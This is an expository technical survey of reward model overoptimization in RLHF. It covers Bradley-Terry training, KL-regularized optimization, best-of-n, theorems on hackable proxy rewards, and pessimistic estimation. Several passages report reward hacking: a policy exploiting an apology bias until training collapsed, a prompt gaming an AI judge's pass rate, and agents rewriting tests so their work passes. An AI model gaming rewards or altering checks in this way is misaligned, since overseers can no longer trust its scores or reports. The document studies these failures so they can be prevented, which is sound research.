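# Reward model architecture as an inductive bias against overoptimization

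## Reward models, optimization pressure and inductive bias

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, a prediction of how much a person would like the response. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a training run can produce hundreds of thousands of responses, far more than people can grade. The reward model grades them instead, and training adjusts the language model to produce responses that score well. But the scores are only predictions, and under enough optimization pressure the language model drifts toward responses that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this overoptimization when the score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers stalls or falls.

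Many remedies for overoptimization keep the reward model's design and instead collect better data or limit how far training goes. Others change how the network turns text into a score, whether it sums the score from smaller parts, how large it is, or which scores it can give. These design changes rely on inductive bias, which is whatever leads a learner to one function rather than another that fits its data equally well.

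### From comparisons to a score

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) traces the standard three-stage pipeline to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on example conversations. They then collect preference pairs, in which an annotator picks the better of two responses to a prompt, and train a reward model on them. InstructGPT's reward model used about 33,000 prompts. In the last stage, developers optimize the language model, now called the policy, against the reward model. They use a frozen copy from before this stage, the reference policy, to measure how far the policy has moved.

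The reward model normally starts life as a language model too. Its builders remove the layer that predicts the next word and attach a scalar head, a single linear layer with one output. Everything below the head is the backbone. The backbone turns the prompt $x$ and response $y$ into a list of numbers at the final token, the hidden state $h(x,y)$, and the head takes a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y) = w^\top h(x,y) + b$$

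In LLaMA 7B, a mid-sized open model, the hidden state has 4,096 entries.

Annotators supply choices and no numbers, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It gives every item a positive strength $p$ and sets the chance that item $i$ beats item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ turns this into

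$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points means 88%. The Bradley-Terry loss for a pair with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the annotator's actual choice:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

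When the backbone is fixed, fitting the head is logistic regression on the difference between two feature vectors, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In practice developers usually train the backbone as well, and Lambert notes in his book of the same title that they mostly stop after one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

### Two ways to apply pressure

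Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Left unchecked, this can carry the policy a long way from sensible text, so the usual objective subtracts a penalty for drift:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

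The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own responses. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. $\beta$ sets the penalty per nat, and researchers often call the total drift they allow a KL budget.

This objective has an exact solution. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the problem into minimizing the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Now define

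$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The quantity to minimize is then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The policy has no influence on $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions match, so the optimum is $\pi^*$. In words, the best policy takes each response's old probability and multiplies it by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$.

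The exponential can greatly amplify a reward model's rare errors. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference policy gives some bad response a probability of one in a million, but the reward model scores it two points above everything else. The exponential multiplies that response's probability relative to the others by $e^{20}$, about 485 million, so it ends up with 99.8% of the probability. Real training only approximates $\pi^*$, and it can't reinforce a response that the policy never samples. Still, the formula shows why rare errors matter much more than the reward model's average accuracy would suggest.

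Best-of-n leaves the weights alone. It samples $n$ responses from the reference policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The resulting drift has a simple ceiling, which Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, takes from work by Beirami and colleagues:

$$\mathrm{KL} \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 8{,}192$ this is $9.01 - 1.00$, or about 8.0 nats. For $n = 16$ it is about 1.8. Once $n$ is large, each doubling adds only about 0.7 nats, so best-of-n needs very many samples to move far from the initial policy. Even 8,192 draws would include the one-in-a-million response above for fewer than one prompt in a hundred. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning typically reaches a much larger KL than best-of-n does. A reward model that works well under best-of-n may therefore never have been tested on the responses that would make it fail.

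### Proxy reward, gold reward and the apologizing policy

The proxy reward is the learned score that training optimizes. Developers want to improve the true quality of responses, which nobody can observe directly. Experimenters therefore use a stand-in for it, the gold reward, which often comes from a second, much larger reward model, as in the 2023 scaling study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They train the policy on the proxy reward alone but track both. Overoptimization is the regime in which gold reward falls as proxy reward continues to rise.

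Reward hacking is a wider term that covers any behaviour that scores well on the proxy by exploiting its errors, whether or not true quality drops. Wahi describes a production case that involved no changes to model weights. A revised prompt raised an AI judge's pass rate for "rationale alignment" from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary the judge favoured. The system's precision at finding defects, its actual task, did not change.

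*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that learned during training to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy discovered this pattern during reinforcement learning and kept exploiting it, and the training run collapsed. This single example does not show how often such failures happen. Apologies are easy to exploit because they require no knowledge of the subject and can be added to almost any answer. The paper lists similar cues that policies have exploited, including length, markdown formatting and emojis.

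Overoptimization differs from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. In overoptimization, as Lambert stresses, the policy does get better at the task it was set, even on new prompts, but the task was the wrong one. Lambert reproduces a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues that shows the divergence without a gold standard. They split a preference dataset in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against one of the two. After roughly 150,000 training samples, gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. Since both models had learned the same kind of preferences from the same kind of data, the policy's later gains were largely particular to the model it was optimized against.

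True reward commonly rises and then falls as optimization pressure increases, but this is not guaranteed. If the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant, its scores are wrong but it still ranks every output correctly, so best-of-n does no harm however large n is. Wahi also cites an analysis of selection methods by Khalaf and colleagues in which, depending on the conditions, true reward can improve steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Distance from the reference policy doesn't determine the outcome either, because a policy can move far in a direction where the proxy is accurate, or find an exploit after barely moving.

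### Where learned rewards remain in use

One way to avoid overoptimizing a learned reward model is to do without one, and developers have largely done so where a program can check the answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives the policy a reward for a correct final answer in mathematics or for code that passes its tests. DeepSeek R1, the reasoning model that popularized the method, got its main reasoning ability this way. By 2026, much of the effort that once went into RLHF had shifted to this kind of training, and Lambert now describes RLHF as one component of a longer post-training process.

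Learned reward models are still used for qualities that no checker can assess, such as tone, style, helpfulness in open conversation, and the many preferences that people can recognize but not specify. The final stage of R1's training, for example, combined verifiable rewards on reasoning problems with preference-trained reward models for general use. Developers also use reward models to filter training data and to choose among sampled answers.

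Checkable rewards also have loopholes. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) observes that when a checker examines only the final answer, it gives the same reward to a sound derivation and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. Agents that can edit files can also rewrite the tests. Checkers have therefore reduced the range of tasks that use learned rewards, but they have not eliminated reward hacking. Where learned rewards are still used, the reward model's errors matter as much as before.

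### What the preference data leave open

Those errors have a structure that depends partly on what comparisons can establish about the reward. The Bradley-Terry loss contains only differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt and subtracting 12 from every response to another doesn't change the loss. The data therefore determine the reward at best up to a constant that may vary from prompt to prompt. This particular ambiguity is harmless because $Z(x)$ absorbs the constant, which cancels it out of $\pi^*$, and the constant can't change which of $n$ responses to a prompt scores highest.

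The harmful gap is in the preference data's coverage. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, and a preference dataset compares perhaps a few hundred thousand. If a reward model were a lookup table with a separate entry for every response, training would adjust the entries for the responses it had seen and leave all the others unchanged. A real reward model's score for a new response comes from how its architecture and training generalize from the responses in the dataset.

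Even when a response appears in the data, the data may not reveal why it was preferred. Liu and colleagues use a running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answers "Jacob Zuma." The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that this was true as of its last update and suggests checking a current source. The annotator preferred the second answer, which was correct but also longer and more cautious, so we can't tell from this pair which of the three qualities explains the preference.

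In this invented example, the backbone extracts only two features from a response, the number of useful facts and the number of apologies. Reward A counts the facts and reward B counts the apologies. The new response in the last row answers the same prompt as pair 3.

| Response | Useful facts | Apologies | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, chosen | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Pair 1, rejected | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
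| Pair 2, chosen | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Pair 2, rejected | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pair 3, chosen | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Pair 3, rejected | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| New response | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

On the three training pairs, rewards A and B both score the chosen response higher, by 1, 2 and 1 points. Their Bradley-Terry losses are therefore identical, about 0.25 on average, and these pairs cannot distinguish them. They disagree on the new response, which contains six apologies and no content. With $\beta = 1$, optimizing against A makes this response about 55 times less likely relative to the good answer in pair 3, while optimizing against B makes it about 148 times more likely.

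Training a linear head from zero weights produces the average of A and B. In every pair, the chosen response has exactly as many extra apologies as extra facts, so gradient descent raises both weights equally. This average also fits the three pairs, but it gives the new response 3 points and the good answer 2.5. The ordinary inductive bias of a linear head therefore produces a policy that apologizes, even when the labels are correct and the optimization is sufficient.

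If reward B counts apologies only up to two, it still fits all three pairs exactly, but the new response drops from 6 points to 2, and its advantage over the good answer shrinks from a factor of 148 to 2.7. Removing the head's access to the apology count would leave only reward A and eliminate the exploit, whereas removing its access to the facts would leave only B. The reward class, meaning the set of reward functions that an architecture can represent, determines which of these outcomes is possible.

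### The hypothesis and how it could fail

Before RLHF had reached chatbots, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) raised the idea that reward models might need unusual inductive biases. The idea can be tested by changing only the form of the reward model while keeping the preference data and the optimizer the same. Some forms should then deliver higher gold reward at the same KL budget, or delay the point at which gold reward starts to fall. The claim is only that some forms reduce overoptimization. Lambert considers overoptimization unavoidable for any learned reward, and nothing in the toy example contradicts that.

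The hypothesis could be false for several reasons. The problem may come from the labels. If annotators preferred apologetic answers, a reward model that scores apologies highly has learned the preference correctly, and any architecture able to fit the data will do the same. The problem may instead come from the backbone. A head can only use the features it receives, so if the hidden state already mixes correctness with confident tone, a more sophisticated head may do little to separate them.

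Restricting a reward model can remove accurate distinctions along with errors. Human judgments depend on context, and if a reward model is too simple to express that dependence, gold reward will decline gently partly because it never rose very high. The height of the gold-reward peak therefore matters as much as the slope after it. The policy can also still exploit any errors that survive the restriction. The capped reward above protects only against an optimizer that responds to the size of the reward difference. It still ranks six apologies over a good answer, so best-of-n would pick the apologies whenever both appeared among the samples.

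In the formula for $\pi^*$, halving every score has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. A new architecture that differs only in producing smaller scores will therefore look safer than the old one at the same $\beta$, because it weakens the optimization. Comparing the two at equal KL avoids this problem. Best-of-n provides another check, since it depends only on the order of the scores and is unaffected by any rescaling that preserves that order.

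The gold reward can also be misleading. If it comes from a network with the same backbone as the proxy, the two may share errors, and a policy that exploits a shared error will appear to improve on both rewards.

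## What restricting the class of reward functions can guarantee

Restricting the reward model to the right class of functions might make it possible to prove that optimizing the learned score never lowers the true reward, or lowers it by no more than a known amount. Researchers have proved several theorems about when such guarantees exist, but most of the results are negative, and all of them rely on simplified assumptions about how reward models learn.

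### Three sources of error

Write $r^*$ for the true reward and $\hat r$ for the learned one. Now imagine that the developers could collect unlimited comparisons of the same kind as their training data. Several functions in the reward class might fit those comparisons equally well. Let $r_\infty$ be the one that training would choose and $\bar r$ the one closest to the truth. The error of the learned reward is then a sum of three parts:

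$$\hat r - r^* = \underbrace{(\hat r - r_\infty)}_{\text{finite sample}} + \underbrace{(r_\infty - \bar r)}_{\text{missing coverage}} + \underbrace{(\bar r - r^*)}_{\text{limits of the class}}$$

The finite-sample error comes from noise in a limited number of labels, and it shrinks as developers collect more of the same data. The coverage error comes from differences between responses that never appear in the training pairs, so more of the same data doesn't reduce it. The class error remains when no function in the class can represent the true reward.

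Shrinking the class usually reduces the finite-sample error. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves a bound for linear heads that grows roughly with $\sqrt{d/m}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $m$ the number of comparisons. Cutting the features from 4,096 to 1,024 roughly halves the bound. The class error can't fall, because the larger class contains every function in the smaller one. The coverage error can rise or fall. A smaller class has fewer functions that agree on the data and disagree elsewhere, but the restriction may have removed the correct ones, as in the apology example, where it kept the apology count and removed the facts.

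A linear reward with two features shows how large the coverage error can be. Let $c$ be the correctness of an answer, from 0 to 1, and let $L$ be the number of words beyond what the answer needs. The true reward is $c - 0.02L$ and the learned reward is $c + 0.05L$. Both are weighted sums of $c$ and $L$, so the class error is zero. Replacing a correct answer without padding ($c=1$, $L=0$) with a half-correct one with 50 extra words ($c=0.5$, $L=50$) raises the learned reward from 1 to 3 but lowers the true reward from 1 to −0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the padded answer has an 88% chance of winning the comparison according to the learned reward, but only 18% according to the true reward.

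Training could easily miss an error of this kind. If the weight on correctness is fixed at 1 and every training pair compares a correct answer with a wrong one that is two words shorter, the true reward predicts that the correct answer wins 72.3% of the time, and the learned reward predicts 75.0%. Telling these rates apart with any confidence would take about a thousand comparisons. If the policy then starts adding 50 words, 25 times the difference in the training pairs, the disagreement between the two rewards grows from 0.14 points to 3.5.

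A developer who knew that padding is never good could forbid a positive weight on $L$, which would exclude the learned reward and keep the true one. Removing $L$ from the head is a cruder restriction. The resulting reward, $c$, ranks the two answers above correctly but does not penalize padding. If 50 extra words raised correctness from 0.50 to 0.51, $c$ would rise by 0.01 and the true reward would fall by 0.99.

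### Rewards that are safe to optimize without limit

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is safe under any amount of optimization by any method. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

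where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising one can never lower the other.

The proof rests on the fact that expected return is linear. A policy moves through states $s$ and takes actions $a$, and its visit count $\mathcal F^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected number of times it takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less. The return adds up the reward from each visit, so grouping the terms by state and action gives

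$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,\mathcal F^\pi(s,a)$$

When a language model answers one prompt and the whole response is treated as a single action, the visit counts are the probabilities of the responses. The expected return is the average score, weighted by those probabilities.

In this one-prompt case, a short geometric argument gives the main result. Treat each reward as a vector with one entry per response, and subtract its mean, which no policy can affect because probabilities always sum to one. Call the remaining vectors $a$ for the proxy and $b$ for the true reward, with an angle $\theta$ between them. Now change the response probabilities slightly in the direction

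$$v = \frac{a}{\lVert a\rVert} - \frac{b}{\lVert b\rVert}$$

Each unit step along $v$ changes the proxy return by $\lVert a\rVert(1-\cos\theta)$ and the true return by $-\lVert b\rVert(1-\cos\theta)$. Unless $\theta$ is zero, the proxy return rises and the true return falls. A policy that gives every response some probability can take a small step in any direction, so the exploit always exists.

Skalse and colleagues' theorem also covers multi-step problems if states and actions are finite and the reward depends only on the current state and action. Over all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. For a language model, identical ranking means that $\hat r(x,y) = k\,r^*(x,y) + b(x)$, with the same positive $k$ for every prompt. The same condition applies even if we consider only policies that score close to the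 maximum, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. A reward class could guarantee unhackability only if it contained the true reward and training found it exactly.

Even a proxy that orders every response correctly can fail the test. Suppose a good, a middling and a bad response have true rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, and the proxy scores them 1, 0.4 and 0. A policy that always gives the middling response earns 0.6 in true reward and 0.4 on the proxy. A policy that gives the good response half the time and the bad response the other half earns 0.5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward, so the proxy is hackable. Fully optimizing it would still be harmless, because the resulting policy would always give the good response, which also maximizes true reward.

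Non-trivial unhackable pairs of rewards are easier to find when the set of policies is finite. If a developer only has to choose among ten finished checkpoints, small changes to the reward vector don't reverse any strict preference between them. Turning the vector further eventually makes two checkpoints tie, and the new reward then ranks those two equally but still reverses no preference. Skalse and colleagues use this idea to prove that for every reward there is another, non-constant reward that ranks the finite set differently and forms an unhackable pair with it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Reward is linear in visit counts, so along a line it can only rise, fall or stay constant, and any two non-constant rewards must rank the policies either identically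 or in reverse order.

The room for safe proxies is still small. In an environment with two states and two actions, there are four deterministic policies and 24 ways to rank them without ties. Skalse and colleagues found that reward functions can produce only 12 of these rankings. For each of the 12, a simpler reward can assign equal value to exactly one pair of policies without becoming constant. Their theorem for finite sets of policies also proves only that a safe proxy exists, and gives no reason to expect that training on preferences will find it.

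Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hacking strict, arguably too strict. It counts even a loss of a billionth of a point as hacking, and includes exploits that no training run would ever reach. They conclude that developers must prevent hacking by limiting the available policies or the amount of optimization. Their theorem doesn't rule out a restricted reward class that makes the worst available exploit much smaller or much harder to find.

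### Leaving terms out of the reward

A reward model that scores only factual accuracy can't reward flattery or emojis, but a narrower reward can still rank behaviors in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues show this with a robot that either cleans or skips each of three rooms. The true reward gives 1 point each for cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that omits the kitchen never reverses a true preference among the robot's eight deterministic policies. A proxy that counts only the attic does reverse one, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together.

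Ignoring fine detail has similar limits. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that gives 1 point per room is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 points instead, the same proxy ranks the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone. As a rule of thumb, omissions are harmless if everything the proxy leaves out matters less in total than any single thing it includes. In the length example, 50 words of padding lower the true reward as much as going from fully correct to fully incorrect does, so a reward based on correctness alone fails this test.

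Even the cases that are safe for deterministic policies stop being safe when policies can act randomly. If the proxy omits the kitchen, a robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, has a proxy reward and a true reward of 0.5, while a robot that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. Language models sample their responses, so the results for deterministic policies don't carry over to them.

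Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that when resources are scarce, optimizing an objective that omits some of what a person values can make the outcome arbitrarily bad for that person. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but a constraint limits how much of everything is possible at once. A robot optimizes a proxy that increases with some of these attributes and omits the others. If the process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could reduce it further to increase an attribute in the proxy.

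Their example is a content feed whose value is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100. The best feed has 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that optimizes only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1.

The loss can grow without limit if at least one ignored attribute can fall far enough and if, for any given level, the feasible states better than that level form a closed and bounded set. The second condition means roughly that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it holds when, among other requirements, each attribute becomes less and less valuable relative to the resources it requires. Their argument depends on trade-offs between attributes. Where improving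 one quality takes nothing from another, as when an answer can be honest and still be polite, the constraint gives no reason for the ignored quality to collapse.

They also prove a positive result relevant to choosing a reward class. An attribute's sensitivity is the utility it adds per unit of the constraint it uses up. The proxy includes only the attributes with the highest sensitivity in the current state and is computed with the others fixed at their current values. Any sufficiently small change that raises this proxy also raises true utility, provided that the optimizer never wastes resources, utility is concave and smooth, and the constraint is convex and smooth.

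The guarantee ends once the state has moved far enough for an ignored attribute to become important. A person can then replace the proxy. For a reward model, this would mean choosing features that matter most near the reference policy, keeping the KL budget small, and retraining the reward model as the policy moves. The theorem does not determine how small the budget must be.

### Stopping before the true reward falls

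*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) also uses the angle between proxy and true reward. It studies the effect described by the economist Charles Goodhart, in which a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. If we plot every policy in a finite environment by its visit counts, the policies form a solid shape with flat faces. Optimization moves through this shape in the direction of the proxy reward, and the true reward also rises if the angle between the two is less than 90 degrees. Whenever the path reaches a face, it has to turn and continue along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

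They measured how often this happens in grid worlds, random environments and tree-shaped environments, using proxies that blended the true reward with a random one. The true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of the experiments. Almost all the pairs of true and proxy rewards were hackable by the strict definition, so in about four out of five cases an exploit existed but optimization didn't reach it. The percentage is weak evidence about language models because it depends on the environments and on random errors, whereas a learned reward's errors often follow a pattern such as length.

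Suppose a developer knows that the angle between the proxy and true rewards is at most $\theta$. If a step makes an angle $\varphi$ with the proxy, its angle with the true reward could be as large as $\varphi + \theta$. The step is therefore certain to increase the true reward only while $\varphi + \theta$ is less than 90 degrees, or equivalently while $\cos\varphi > \sin\theta$. Here $\cos\varphi$ is the proxy's gain per unit of distance, as a fraction of its maximum, and it can be tracked during training. With a bound of 30 degrees, training has to stop when the gain falls to half its maximum. With a bound of 5 degrees, it can continue until the gain falls to 9%. A reward class that kept the learned reward closer to the true reward would therefore permit more optimization.

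This stopping rule prevented a drop in true reward in every experiment that Karwowski and colleagues ran. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the assumed angle might start to fall. If the assumed angle is too small, the guarantee no longer holds.

Nobody can compute visit counts over every possible response of a language model, and the weights of a linear head are a poor substitute. In the length example, the weight vectors $(1, -0.02)$ and $(1, 0.05)$ are only 4 degrees apart. Measuring length in units of 50 words leaves the rewards unchanged, but the vectors become $(1, -1)$ and $(1, 2.5)$, which are 113 degrees apart. Two linear heads with similar weights can therefore give opposite rankings once a policy reaches large feature values.

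### A correct class can still pick the wrong response

Overoptimization can occur even when the reward class is correct, with fixed features and a true reward exactly linear in them. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four responses, each with two relevant features, whose true weights are −1 and 0.1. All but one of the $m$ comparisons pair responses 1 and 2, which differ only in the second feature. The remaining comparison pairs responses 2 and 3, which differ only in the first.

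Response 2 is one point worse than response 3, but under the Bradley-Terry model an annotator still picks it about 27% of the time. When that happens, the only evidence about the first feature is misleading. Fitting the comparisons then increases that feature's weight until it reaches the limit on the size of the weights. The last column of the table gives the resulting scores for large $m$, using the limit from the proof.

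| Response | First feature | Second feature | True reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The fitted reward ranks response 1 first, although response 4 is better by a full point. More comparisons between responses 1 and 2 wouldn't correct this ranking. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss stays above 0.1 however large $m$ gets. Dropping the first feature from the head wouldn't correct it either, since responses 1 and 4 would then tie at 0.1.

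What the data can establish depends on how the training pairs differ. Let $x_i$ be the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in pair $i$, and let $\Sigma$ be the average of $x_i x_i^\top$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the fitted weights $\hat\theta$ satisfy

$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)(\hat\theta-\theta^*)} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 m} + \lambda B^2}$$

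Here $\theta^*$ are the true weights, $B$ is the limit on their size, $C$ is a constant, and $\lambda$ is a small positive number. The left side scales each error by how much the training pairs vary in its direction. If the pairs never vary in some direction, a large error there adds almost nothing to the left side, so the bound barely restricts it.

The constant $\gamma$ depends on the range of possible scores. $1/\gamma$ is about 9.5 if two responses can differ by at most 2 points, and about 22,000 if they can differ by up to 10. Comparisons with a near-certain outcome carry little information about the exact size of the gap in scores, so a class with a narrow range of scores gets a much better guarantee, provided that the true reward fits in that range.

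Zhu and colleagues avoid the failure with pessimism. Instead of the fitted score, their method uses the lowest score that any plausible set of weights would give, measured relative to a reference feature vector $v$:

$$(\phi(y)-v)^\top\hat\theta \;-\; f\,\big\lVert(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(\phi(y)-v)\big\rVert$$

where $\phi(y)$ is the feature vector of response $y$ and $f$ is the right side of the previous bound. The penalty is large for responses that differ from the reference in ways the data rarely show. In the four-response example, it stays large for responses 1 and 2 however many comparisons arrive, because only one comparison ever tests the first feature. For response 4 it shrinks towards zero, and the method eventually chooses correctly.

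In the length example, suppose the data are consistent with any weight on $L$ between −0.03 and 0.13. This range is centered on the fitted weight of 0.05 and includes the true weight of −0.02. The pessimistic score for a padded answer is then $c - 0.03L$, which gives −1 for the half-correct answer and 1 for the correct one, so the ranking is right again. However, if readers did value longer answers, the pessimistic policy would not produce them until there were enough data to show that preference.

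The method's loss compared with the best policy shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/m}$, multiplied by a term that depends on how well the data cover the best policy's features. This coverage condition doesn't require the data to cover bad responses, because the penalty keeps the policy away from unfamiliar ones. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can beat this rate by more than a constant factor across all problems with the same coverage. A well-chosen class can still improve the result by having fewer features, or features that the available comparisons cover better.

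The guarantee is weaker for nonlinear rewards. Zhu and colleagues' error bound for this case includes a term for the reward function's curvature that doesn't vanish with more data, and they leave open whether it can be removed. Most developers are in this situation because they train the whole backbone.

### Small average errors and rare responses

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on held-out data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2024) proves that a small enough average error guarantees low regret (the shortfall in true reward compared with the best policy). But for any fixed level of error, there are data distributions under which a reward model can meet that level and still lead to a policy with high regret. Penalizing the policy for drifting from a reference policy doesn't remove the problem in general.

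Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show how the gap depends on the reference policy. They take the average squared error $\varepsilon^2$ over the reference policy's own responses, and define the coverage of another policy $\pi$ as

$$C^\pi = \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

A high $C^\pi$ means that $\pi$ favours responses the reference policy rarely gives. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average error on responses from $\pi$ is at most $\sqrt{C^\pi\varepsilon^2}$.

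If the reward model overrates the one-in-a-million response from the previous section by two points and scores everything else perfectly, its average squared error is 0.000004, so $\varepsilon$ is only 0.002. A policy that always gives that response has a coverage value of a million, and the bound on its average error is exactly 2 points. Huang and colleagues prove that this dependence on coverage is unavoidable. For any method that works from samples, reference probabilities and reward scores, there is a problem where the regret is at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, where $C$ is a limit on the coverage value of the comparison policy.

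Best-of-n limits the damage because it can make a response at most $n$ times more likely than before. Huang and colleagues show that once $n$ is large enough, its regret is at most a constant times

$$R_{\max}\,\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\pi^*$ is the policy used for comparison and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The left term falls with more samples, as good candidates become more likely to appear. The right term rises, as do the chances of drawing something that the reward model badly overrates. In the worst case, the whole error falls on responses with a total probability of about $1/n$. They are rare enough to have little effect on the average error, but common enough to turn up among $n$ samples.

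Even with the best choice of $n$, the regret can be as large as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, up to constant and logarithmic factors. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ that is 0.01, ten times what a better selection rule could achieve. Huang and colleagues' better rule replaces the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability much more heavily. The resulting policy multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows linearly with the reward, rather than exponentially as under the KL penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, the overrated response ends up with a probability of 21 in a million, compared with 99.8% under the KL penalty. Each penalty would give the same probability to a rare response that really was two points better.

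On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-$n$ first rose and then fell as $n$ grew, while the proxy reward kept climbing. With the pessimistic rule, accuracy levelled off instead of falling. This rule needed no change to the reward model, so it is a baseline that any new reward architecture should beat.

A small error can also do harm if a policy can exploit it repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an environment with a valuable goal worth $M$ points and an intermediate state that is useful only for reaching it. The proxy's only error is giving $M/20$ points for being in the intermediate state. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to an ordinary state for a long time. If the cycle takes 100 steps and gives no other reward, pursuing the goal earns an average of $M/100$ per step. Staying in the intermediate state earns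 five times as much under the proxy, so an agent that maximizes the proxy never reaches the goal.

The average squared error does not show which responses have large errors. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) use a measure that can be adjusted from the average squared error to the largest squared error on any response. They apply it to a softened best-of-n, which picks one of the $n$ candidates at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely. They find, in both analysis and experiments, that softening reduces overoptimization, especially when the proxy is poor. Like the best-of-n bounds above, their results assume rewards within a fixed range, so they do not cover the heavy-tailed errors possible with unbounded scores.

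If the error on every response were at most $e$, the highest-scoring candidate's true reward would be at most $2e$ below the best candidate's, however many candidates there were. This is because the best candidate's score could be at most $e$ too low and the chosen candidate's at most $e$ too high. The choice of reward class can make a real difference where average squared error describes a reward model's mistakes poorly, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be too pessimistic in such cases.

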